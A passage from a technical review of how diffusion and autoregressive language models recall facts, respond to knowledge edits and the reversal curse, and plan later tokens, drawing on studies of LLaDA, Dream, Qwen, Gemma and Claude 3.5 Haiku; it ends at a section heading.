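Masks may also make layer-0 attention look more important. A mask produces a different query from a real word, so the masked subject attends to other tokens differently. Restoring layer 0 corrects this and also brings back information about the particular subject. This could be why Guo and colleagues found a large effect of early attention in LLaDA, while Park and Jo singled out only Qwen2.5 and Dream.

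Other differences in method also prevent a comparison of the two studies' recovery figures. Park and Jo restored one position at a time, while Guo and colleagues restored the whole subject. Park and Jo also tested only one-token answers and always used eight masks, while Guo and colleagues used one mask for each token in the object.

The location of the early site is probably more reliable than the size of its effect. Meng and colleagues tried two other kinds of noise on GPT-2 and also damaged the token after the subject. The effects became weaker, but the same sites stood out. Meng and colleagues didn't test mask tokens, which GPT-2 doesn't have. Replacing the subject with another real name, such as "Rome" for "Paris", would work in GPT-2, BERT and LLaDA and would give each model an input similar to its training text.

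## Why do edits and reversed questions fail in some models and not in others?

If a model looks up facts with a key, it can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned when a question produces a different key. An autoregressive model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Similarly, an edit that changes the answer to one question may not change the answer to a reworded or reversed question about the same fact. Diffusion models usually handle reversed questions better because their training includes predicting A from B, but they still get many wrong. They are also harder to edit when the new answer is several tokens long.

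### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that has learned "The capital of France is Paris" may be unable to name the country whose capital is Paris. Strong models can often work out the reverse when the sentence is in the prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving the fact from the weights.

Training a next-token model on "A is B" teaches it to predict B from A, but not A from B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, training can bring the probability of B given A close to 1 while the probability of A given B stays no higher than chance.

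Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, blame the fixed order of prediction. The probability of a pair can be split into two predictions in either order:

$$p(A,B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$$

Next-token training on "A is B" teaches a model only to predict B from A. Masked training hides A in some examples and B in others, so the model learns to predict each from the other. Kitouni and colleagues found in controlled tests that masked models trained at every masking rate, as diffusion models are, were less prone to the reversal curse, the failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from training. LLaDA also beat GPT-4o when Nie and colleagues gave the models a line from a Chinese poem and asked for the line before it, though the two models differ in far more than their training objective.

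### Why hiding A isn't enough

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in this explanation. Suppose the training text contains "Alice's child is Bob". Masking "Alice" teaches the model to predict that name from a "Bob" to its right. In the reversed question, "Bob's parent is ?", "Bob" is to the left of the missing name, an arrangement the model has never trained on.

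They show how the learning can carry over in a one-layer diffusion model. Before the softmax, the score of token *a* at a masked position *i* is

$$z_i(a) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, Y_{a,x_j}$$

*A* is the attention, and *Y* measures how strongly the token at position *j* supports *a*. Rotary encodings don't change the values, so *Y* is the same whether "Bob" is on the left or the right. Training on "?'s child is Bob" raises *Y* for "Alice" given "Bob", which also helps the model answer the reversed question as long as the mask still attends to "Bob". In a next-token model, training on "Alice's child is Bob" raises *Y* for "Bob" given "Alice".

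To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", always with the lowercase letter first and placeholders in the other positions. The models then had to predict "d" from a "D" placed before it. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | 10 positions | 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, learned position vectors | 11.5 | 27.8 |
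| Diffusion, rotary encodings | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| Diffusion, ALiBi | 99.8 | 99.5 |

Every model scored at least 97% on the order it had trained on. The three diffusion models had the same objective and bidirectional attention, so changing the position encoding was enough to raise reversed accuracy from 12% to almost 100%. BERT's learned position vectors also make its values depend on position. If the one-layer result holds for deeper networks, BERT should be worse at reversing facts than a similar model with rotary encodings, but the experiments didn't include BERT.

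The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the reverse of "child", though it does explain how the evidence linking "Bob" to "Alice" survives a change of position.

Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned large models on facts stated in one direction. Each cell shows accuracy in the trained direction, followed by accuracy on reversed questions.

| Training facts | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
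|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 77 / 48 | 62 / 50 | 90 / 0.5 |
| Child to parent | 88 / 44 | 83 / 54 | 89 / 1.4 |
| T-REx, mixed relations | 92 / 82 | 83 / 35 | 90 / 2.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 never exceeded 16% on reversed questions. Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is fairly informative because both models trained on the same sentences in the experiment. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the attention mask. Dream's result also shows that a next-token model can acquire much of the ability to answer reversed questions by being converted to a diffusion model.

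### Diffusion models that still fail

He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, argue that diffusion models suffer from the reversal curse too. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer questions in that form. It answered four kinds of question with the following accuracy:

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
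| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

The second question goes from A to B, the same direction as in training, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on the reversed question "Who is B's child?". Much of the failure must therefore come from the change in wording. This fits the evidence that the key in a diffusion model contains the relation as worded in the question.

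LLaDA named a company's chief executive 84% of the time, and 78% of the time when the question was reworded. When the question was reversed, it named the company from the executive only 0.3% of the time.

The training method may explain part of this. He and colleagues trained LLaDA with random words masked for only 3 passes through the statements. They then trained it for 50 passes on questions with only the answer masked, so for most of the training LLaDA predicted B from A and never A from B. In the company data, every answer during those 50 passes was a person, which could have discouraged LLaDA from answering with a company. Masking random words in the second stage would test this explanation. If that removed most of the gap, the results would support the factorisation account rather than count against it.

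DiffER is a training method meant to fix the reversal problem. It masks whole names at once and adds reversed statements and examples of inverse relations to the training data. It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, which is about 47 more correct answers across 1,513 pairs. Since the training data included reversed versions of 200 pairs, the gain may not reflect a general ability to reverse facts.

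### How an edit works

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model and tries to leave the rest alone. The locate-then-edit methods use causal tracing to choose an MLP, then change its second matrix *W*, which maps keys to values. To change Lionel Messi's club from FC Barcelona to Inter Miami, an editor takes these steps:

1. Run the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and record the key *k* at the last token of "Messi".
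2. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a new value *v\** that makes the model answer "Inter Miami" when it replaces the MLP's output there.
3. Change *W* so that *k* produces *v\**.

ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced with their tracing experiments, does the last step with a single update:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

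*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and dividing by it keeps the update away from directions that many other inputs use. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v\**. For any other key *k′*, the output changes by the same vector times

$$\alpha = \hat{k}^\top k'$$

When α is 1, a question activates the whole edit, and when α is 0, the edit has no effect on the answer. A good edit has a high α for every way of asking about Messi's club and a low α for all other questions. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

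### "Inter Miami" in two steps

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to diffusion models by placing one mask after the prompt for each token of the new answer. The table shows the context for each prediction while the editor fits *v\** and later when the model generates text, assuming "Inter" and "Miami" are one token each.

| | Context for "Inter" | Context for "Miami" |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, fitting | plays for | plays for Inter |
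| Autoregressive, writing | plays for | plays for Inter |
| Diffusion, fitting | plays for ? ? | plays for ? ? |
| Diffusion, writing "Inter" first | plays for ? ? | plays for Inter ? |

The edit was made without the last context, in which "Inter" is visible. "Messi" can attend to "Inter", which may change the key at "Messi" and weaken the edit. The remaining mask can also attend to "Inter", so the model might complete the name as Inter Milan, a more familiar club. In an autoregressive model, a later word can't change the key at "Messi".

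The standard benchmark hides this problem, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. Park and Jo therefore built a test from another dataset, with 200 facts for each answer length. These are the percentages of edits that produced the new answer:

| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, repaired | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
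| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The repair also fits *v\** to partly filled answers. For "Inter Miami", the editor fits *v\** to two masks about half the time, and to "Inter ?" or "? Miami" the rest of the time. The edited layers and the formula for the weights stay the same. With AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that protects other facts more strictly, the repair raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers from 34% to 91%.

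Half-filled states clearly do some harm. Park and Jo selected cases in which the edited LLaDA predicted the whole answer correctly when every answer token was masked, then revealed the correct first token. The model then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33% of two-token answers and 53% of four-token answers.

But these half-filled states can't account for most of the loss, although the paper presents them as its source. In another test, LLaDA filled every position of the answer in a single pass, so no half-filled states occurred. Edits with three-token answers succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 33% when LLaDA filled one position at a time. For four-token answers, the figures were 31% and 27%. Most of the failures were therefore already present when the whole answer was masked.

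A more likely reason for the rest is that the edit has to do more when the whole answer is masked. In LLaMA-3, the edit has to produce "Inter", which then helps the model predict "Miami". In LLaDA's first pass, one vector at "Messi" has to specify all the answer's tokens before any of them is visible. The repair also raised single-pass success on four-token answers to 72%, so it must do more than prepare the edit for partly filled answers. Perhaps fitting *v\** to varied inputs makes it less sensitive to small errors when MEMIT writes many facts into the same weights.

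Long answers also cause errors in diffusion models outside editing. He et al. attributed 27% of LLaDA's errors in their first experiment to broken names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn".

### Edits that reach other questions

An edit can also succeed on its own prompt and fail on every other question about the fact. Suppose an editor changes the capital of England to Paris. For the reversed question, "Paris is the capital of", the edited model should now prefer "England" to "France". Guo and colleagues tested this on BAKE, a benchmark of reversible edits:

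| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, many masked views | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A forward edit, which targets only the prediction of B from A, had no effect on reversed questions, where B is given and A is the answer. Diffusion models can answer such questions after ordinary masked training because that training sometimes hides A, so the model must also predict A from the rest of the text.

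The best method, Multi-View Edit, starts from one sentence and makes several masked views of it. Some views hide the new object and 40% or 70% of the relation words, and others add text before or after the sentence. For the reverse direction, the method puts "Paris" into the sentence, hides "England", and reads the key at "Paris". It then fits one value per direction to all the views and averages their keys. With only as many views as the simpler two-way edit, it still scored 63.8% in LLaDA, so its advantage doesn't come from using more views.

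Guo and colleagues explain the gains through α. On reversed questions, its average in LLaDA was 0.08 after a forward edit, 0.56 once they added a reverse key, and 0.61 with all the views. The first increase in α accounts well for the first improvement, from 22.5% to 42.0%. The second improvement was just as large, but α barely rose, so it probably came from a better value rather than a better match with the key.

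The paper contrasts these results with published ones for autoregressive models, where the same score rose by less than three points. These comparisons do not clearly show a difference between the two kinds of model. ROME and MEMIT edit only the forward direction, and forward-only edits did not raise the score in the diffusion models either. BIRD, which adds a bidirectional objective, also raised the score by less than three points, but on different models and facts. A fairer test would give Qwen2.5 a second edit with the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and the answer "England".

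These percentages also come from a forced choice between two answers, which is easier than writing one. On 2,272 questions that each model had answered wrongly, Multi-View Edit produced an answer at least partly right in 32.5% of cases for LLaDA and 44.6% for Dream. With reworded questions, the figures fell to 25.5% and 39.3%. On a score that gives half credit for partly correct answers, adding Park and Jo's half-filled answers to the views raised LLaDA from 0.25 to 0.43 on the original questions and from 0.19 to 0.35 on reworded ones, so the two repairs address different problems.

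### Tracing along the denoising steps

Results from a third method appear to contradict those from the other two about where diffusion models recall facts. In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (June 2026) traced eight facts through LLaDA over eight denoising steps. They added noise to the subject at every step, restored one layer's clean output at one step, and measured the probability of the answer at later steps. Restoration had the largest effect in the residual stream in layers 8 to 19, at the second and third steps. They conclude that the early MLP site found in autoregressive models disappears.

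That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the results. Yao and colleagues restored one MLP at a time, and Guo and colleagues also found almost no effect from any single MLP, although the early ones together recovered most of the answer. The residual stream at layer 8 already contains the output of the MLPs below it, so we would expect a strong effect there if those MLPs had retrieved the fact.

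The timing is also hard to interpret. LLaDA normally carries only the tokens it has filled in from one step to the next, so a restoration can affect later steps only by changing those tokens. The peak at the second and third steps may show when LLaDA fills in influential words rather than when it retrieves the fact.

TimeROME-DLM adds a correction to the residual stream at layer 19 in every denoising step, leaving the weights unchanged. The correction is larger when the current vector resembles the stored vector for a subject. Yao and colleagues mainly used it to make LLaDA forget facts about fictional authors by steering it towards "I don't know." The table shows how far the log probability of the answers fell, in nats.

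| Setting | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Strong | 83.2 | 54.3 |

The setting that produced the headline drop of 83 nats also badly damages the facts that LLaDA should keep. The weak setting protects those facts but makes LLaDA forget very little. Yao and colleagues also report that MEMIT barely works on diffusion models, whereas Park and Jo achieved over 90% success with one-token answers. The tasks differ, and a sentence-long answer would have the problem that Park and Jo found with long answers.

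### What a successful edit shows about storage

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact at the edited site. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer identified by causal tracing isn't necessarily the best one to edit. In diffusion models, Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, and that edits at the first token of the subject also worked well.

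An edit only has to add a vector strong enough to produce the new answer, so the old association may remain elsewhere in the network. TimeROME-DLM is an extreme case, because it can suppress an answer without changing the weights that encode it. A failed edit also does not necessarily mean that the site was wrong. In LLaDA, four-token edits failed at the same site where one-token edits worked, and the repair made most of them succeed without changing the site.

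The forward-only edits suggest that an editor has to change each direction of a fact separately, even though LLaDA uses the same early layers for both.

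## How far does a next-token predictor prepare for later tokens?

In GPT-2, the vector at "Iron Man" contains associations such as "Marvel" and "Stark" that later positions can use, though neither is likely to be the next word. Next-token training can produce this preparation because it adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors on later tokens too. In ordinary text, small models gain little from it, though larger ones seem to gain more. There is less evidence that models choose words that lead to a particular ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku does so in some rhyming poems, but most of the open models tested so far don't, or do so only over a few words.

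Researchers use "planning" for three different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A later token is decodable | A probe can predict it from an earlier vector |
| The model uses that information | Changing the vector changes the later token |
| The model chooses the words in between to fit the later token | Changing the vector also changes those words, so that they lead up to the new token |

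In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish forward planning, in which a model's representation of a later token causes it to write that token, from backward planning, in which the representation causes it to choose earlier words that fit the token. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at "Texas" may cause the model to write "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model can write "is" without having computed the answer. They also point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting takes no planning.

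### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Let ℓ_j be the loss at position *j*, and let θ_i stand for the weights as position *i* uses them. All positions share the same weights, so the gradient adds up the effect of every use on its own loss and on every later one:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction, while those with *j* > *i* change what position *i* computes so that a later position can predict better. In "Paris is the capital of France", the loss on "France" also adjusts the computation at "Paris". Only the last layer's output receives no gradient from later losses, because later positions don't use it.

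*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why vectors at early positions contain information that is useful at later ones. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position only because later positions need it. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help later. Either could explain GPT-2's associations for "Iron Man", because knowing that a text is about a Marvel character also helps predict the next word.

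The distinction between computing for the current prediction and computing for later ones doesn't apply cleanly to LLaDA. A next-token model has to use the same vector at each position for both. LLaDA's loss covers only masked tokens, so whatever the model computes at a visible position can only help predict tokens at other positions.

### Training a model to ignore the future

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues removed the terms with *j* > *i* from the gradient. They call this myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones and learn what to read from them, but they can't change what the earlier positions compute. The resulting weights satisfy

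$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where the last θ is the copy used at position *i* itself and the others belong to the positions before it. Each position does as well as it can on its own prediction and takes the past as given. If breadcrumbs are enough, a myopic model should have almost the same loss as an ordinary one.

The first experiment uses a task built to reward pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers, each with a switch that is on with probability *p*. The model has to return the current number *x* when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A two-layer transformer can calculate each sine at its own position in the first layer and add up ten of them in the second. Without that preparation, it has to calculate all ten sines in one layer. The table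 shows the loss divided by *p*. A model that always returned zero would score 1.26.

| Chance that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

In the ordinary models, a probe could read the sine of the current number after the first layer, but not the sines of earlier numbers, as expected if the model pre-caches. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, the model still calculated the sines, although about 90% of them were never needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

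The result was different for language. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A third model, which couldn't read from earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, and the remaining 6% or so is attributed to pre-caching.

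Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions. A new model received the ordinary model's past states and was trained at each position only to predict that position's next token. Its loss was 3.26, which was 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model were giving up much of its capacity to help later positions, the gain should have been larger.

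Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a family of next-token models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two widened as the models grew. Because all the models started from weights shaped by ordinary training, the myopic versions may have kept some preparation that myopic training alone would not have taught them, which would make the measured gaps too small. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

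A gap in loss also doesn't show what the model prepared. The gap could come from a guess at a particular later word, facts about a subject, or a summary of the topic.

### Reading later tokens from one vector

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how well later tokens can be predicted from a single vector. They took the vector at one position and layer of GPT-J and inserted it into a separate run of GPT-J, after a short prompt trained for this purpose. For the token after the next one, the second run's prediction matched the first's more than 48% of the time. A bigram baseline, which predicts from counts of word pairs, reached 20.1%.

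Accuracy was highest for vectors from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy was also higher when the model was more confident, at 26% where confidence was below 30% and 95% where confidence was above 90%.

The 48% probably overstates how much the vector contains. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The second run also received the tokens in between. If the vector comes from "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J receives "New" before predicting "York", and could often predict "York" from that word alone. Linear probes, which received only the vector, matched GPT-J's output about 25% of the time at layer 14, not far above the baseline.

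More recent probes suggest that information about later tokens fades quickly with distance in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and found that accuracy fell steadily as the target token got further away. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ma and Rui used only 1,000 training sequences, so a better probe might detect information about more distant tokens.

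In rhyming couplets, by contrast, the probes could often predict the word that would end the second line from the line break after the first, about eight tokens earlier. But the line break can attend to the word before it, so its vector may simply contain that word's sound. Finding the rhyme in the vector also doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied the model with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the model's MLPs using many, often interpretable features.

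At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and, through features that respond to comparisons, to the earlier word "like".

The researchers tested this by changing the features:

1. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model led up to "habit" instead, with different words in between.
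2. When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
3. When they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

These results support all three claims in the first table. The changes to the earlier words are the strongest evidence, because a model that only remembered which word to end on wouldn't need to alter the rest of the line. One of the successful lines in the paper ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the features may represent an idea as well as a word.

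The experiments don't show how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also tested different positions in only one poem. Adding a feature by hand shows that the model can write towards a word it is given, which is easier than finding one itself.

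We also cannot attribute the planning to next-token prediction alone, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further to be an assistant, and that training may have contributed. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output puts more pressure on it to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier words.

### The same test in open models

Several groups have since looked for a plan at the line break in models with public weights. Ma and Rui used activation patching. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a run on a couplet with a different rhyme, then checked whether the model's second line ended in the new rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) instead steered models by adding a direction for a family of rhymes. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried both methods on smaller models.

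| Model | Intervention at the line break | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | patching, all layers | new rhyme in 0.9% of lines, against 0.3% without patching |
| Llama 3.1 8B | steering | none |
| Gemma 2 9B | steering | moves to the chosen rhyme family |
| Gemma-3-27B | patching, best layer | new rhyme in 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | patching, any layer | close to none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | patching, any layer | close to none |

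In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. When Ma and Rui patched the outputs of five attention heads at the line break, the model switched rhymes in 46% of lines. The 63% in the table comes from only five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Still, 63% is far above the results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

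Size alone can't explain the differences in the table, since the largest model shows almost no effect. Both models with a clear effect belong to Google's Gemma family, so architecture or training data may matter, but no one has tested which. All of these models were trained to predict the next token and only two show a clear effect, so that objective is evidently not enough to produce a usable plan at the line break.

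Information can be decodable from a model's activations but unused. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, probes could decode the rhyme from the vector at the line break, yet replacing that vector hardly changed the output. Replacing the vector at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. A transformer can attend to that word from any later position, so there is no obvious need to store the rhyme anywhere else.

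Jacopin's steering results show how a strong effect can look like planning. Adding a feature for a word at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines by Gemma 2 2B, but the rhyme several words later didn't change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which begins with the added word but keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin used features that directly raise the probability of a word, so they may have been a poor way to change a plan. The patching test, which doesn't use features, also showed no plan, but only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough to be tested this way. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation.

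### Choosing words to reach a later one

Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first tested the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is probably "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

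Researchers found features for "accountant" that were already active at the word "is". Removing these features made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features. The "accountant" features must therefore work partly through features for the article, the kind of step that backward planning requires.

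Smaller models sometimes had the information but didn't use it. Given a sentence in which four of five dogs leave, they could calculate that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Even a myopic model could learn this kind of lookahead, so it isn't pre-caching. The model needs to guess "accountant" to predict "an", so the loss at the current position rewards the guess directly. More generally, people often know where a sentence is going when they write it, so guessing the ending can help a model predict their next word. By contrast, only the later losses reward storing "rabbit" at a line break for use several words later, unless doing so also helps to predict the first word of the line.

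Over longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen found mostly forward planning. They suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

Steering also changed the words in between, but the changed words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from the steered and original lines and having the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each. Qwen3 seems to begin the line with little information about how it will end, then get the rhyme by attending back to the first line when the end is near.

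In a small minority of couplets, the largest models prepared a short phrase. A feature for "night", for example, became active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features while the model continued a children's story could make the model write the whole phrase.

### A plan that next-token training fails to learn

Next-token training can fail on tasks that require a plan from the first token, even when the tasks look easy. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used graphs in which several arms extend from one starting point. Suppose the arms are 7–4–6–1, 7–2–9–5 and 7–8–3–0. The model receives the connections in shuffled order and has to write the path from 7 to 5, which is 7, 2, 9, 5.

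Next-token training uses teacher forcing, so the model always predicts from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong. Once the model is given the 2, it can find the 9 by looking up a single connection, and then the 5 in the same way. Only predicting the 2 requires working out which arm leads to 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

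The cheat removes most of the training signal. When the model can predict the later nodes by looking up connections, their losses are close to zero, and so are the gradients they contribute at earlier positions. Only the loss on the first node still trains the model to find the right arm, and that isn't enough for it to learn how. With three arms, the model guesses and is right a third of the time. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started a trained model on an arbitrary arm, it followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

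They then trained models without the correct earlier tokens, so the models had to predict the whole path at once. These models couldn't use the cheat, and they could learn the first node. This result supports the view that teacher forcing caused the failure, since the task itself had not changed.

Later papers accept much of this account but leave it uncertain how far it applies. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that training without the correct earlier tokens didn't work consistently. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), a GPT-style model can represent a solution to the task, so the problem is learning it, and it is still unknown whether teacher forcing can ever teach it.

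Next-token models can still learn to look ahead, since the larger Qwen3 models learned to choose "an" under the same kind of training. The difference may be that text lets a model practise the necessary steps separately. The model often has to predict "accountant" from a description of the job, and it can reuse that skill to choose the article. In the graph task, the cheat lets the model skip tracing an arm back from its end, so it never practises the step it needs for the first node.

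Training a model without showing it the correct earlier tokens resembles what a diffusion model does when its whole answer is masked, so planning tasks are a natural test for diffusion models.

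## What does any-order generation change inside a diffusion model?

When its whole answer is masked, a diffusion model can't solve the graph task by looking up each node from the previous one, because the previous one is masked too. It has to predict the whole path in one pass. Its training also covers every other mix of visible and masked tokens, so it can fill the gaps in any order. A good order makes a very large difference on some logic puzzles, but on maths and code, letting the model choose the order freely helps little and often hurts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the models' outputs, so it reveals little about their internal mechanisms.

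### An average over every order

Suppose a model predicts the *n* tokens of a text one at a time in a random order σ, using the tokens it has already received. Its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\sigma(j)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)\right]$$

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, prove that this equals the masked diffusion loss if the network doesn't take the noise level *t* as an input. To see why, consider the moment when *k* tokens are still missing. Because the order is random, every set *M* of *k* positions is equally likely to be the missing one, and every position in *M* is equally likely to come next. The expected loss at that step is therefore the average loss over the positions in *M*. Adding up the steps gives

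$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{|M|=k}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\right]$$

This is the version of the diffusion loss that draws *k* uniformly from 1 to *n* and weights the sum by *n*/*k*. Training on random orders is older than diffusion language models. *DUEL* (2026) traces it to order-agnostic NADE, a 2014 model.

A diffusion model can generate the six words of "Paris is the capital of France" in 720 orders. "Capital" comes last in 120 of them, and the model predicts it from the same five words each time. Because orders share predictions like this, all 720 require only 192 conditional probabilities.

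In training, a diffusion model predicts all the masked tokens in one pass, each as if it were the next to be revealed, rather than working through an order step by step.

### Lookahead in the output

Pal and colleagues had to train probes and special prompts to find out what information GPT-J's vectors contained about later tokens, but researchers can read LLaDA's probabilities at any masked position after any denoising step.

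A readable guess at a later token shows only that the token is decodable, which is the weakest of the three claims about planning. Within a pass, other positions can attend to the vector at a distant mask, so a guess about the end of a sentence could influence the words before it. But the model could also compute each guess from the prompt independently of the others. Between passes, LLaDA keeps only the tokens it has filled in, so it has to recompute its guesses for the remaining masks. The guesses may also be inconsistent, as when the model ranks Paris highest in one gap and Italy highest in another.

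### Why some orders are harder

A model trained on every order has to make some very hard predictions. For example, if a text contains a random password and its cryptographic hash, a model could learn to compute the hash from the password, but not the password from the hash.

Kim and colleagues show that far less contrived data can cause the same problem. In one example, some tokens give the colours of objects, and others state whether two objects differ in colour. Each statement is trivial to predict from the colours, but working out the colours from only some of the statements can be extremely hard. If a conjecture from statistical physics is true, no fast algorithm can do it at certain masking rates, even though the visible statements contain useful information about the colours.

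In ordinary text, the differences are smaller. Like Xue and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that causal transformers trained on a fixed random order did worse than a left-to-right model. Models trained on orders closer to left-to-right performed somewhere in between. Rotary encodings favour left-to-right order, so Kim and colleagues used learned position vectors instead.

They also scored one diffusion model in different orders. Its loss was 3.17 from left to right, 3.21 in partly shuffled orders and 3.25 in random orders, so it did best in an order it almost never encountered in training. For the middle token of a 1,024-token text, *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) puts the chance that random masking leaves exactly the left half visible at about 10⁻³¹⁰. The model must have learned to predict from left-to-right contexts by training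 on other contexts.

### Choosing the order on puzzles

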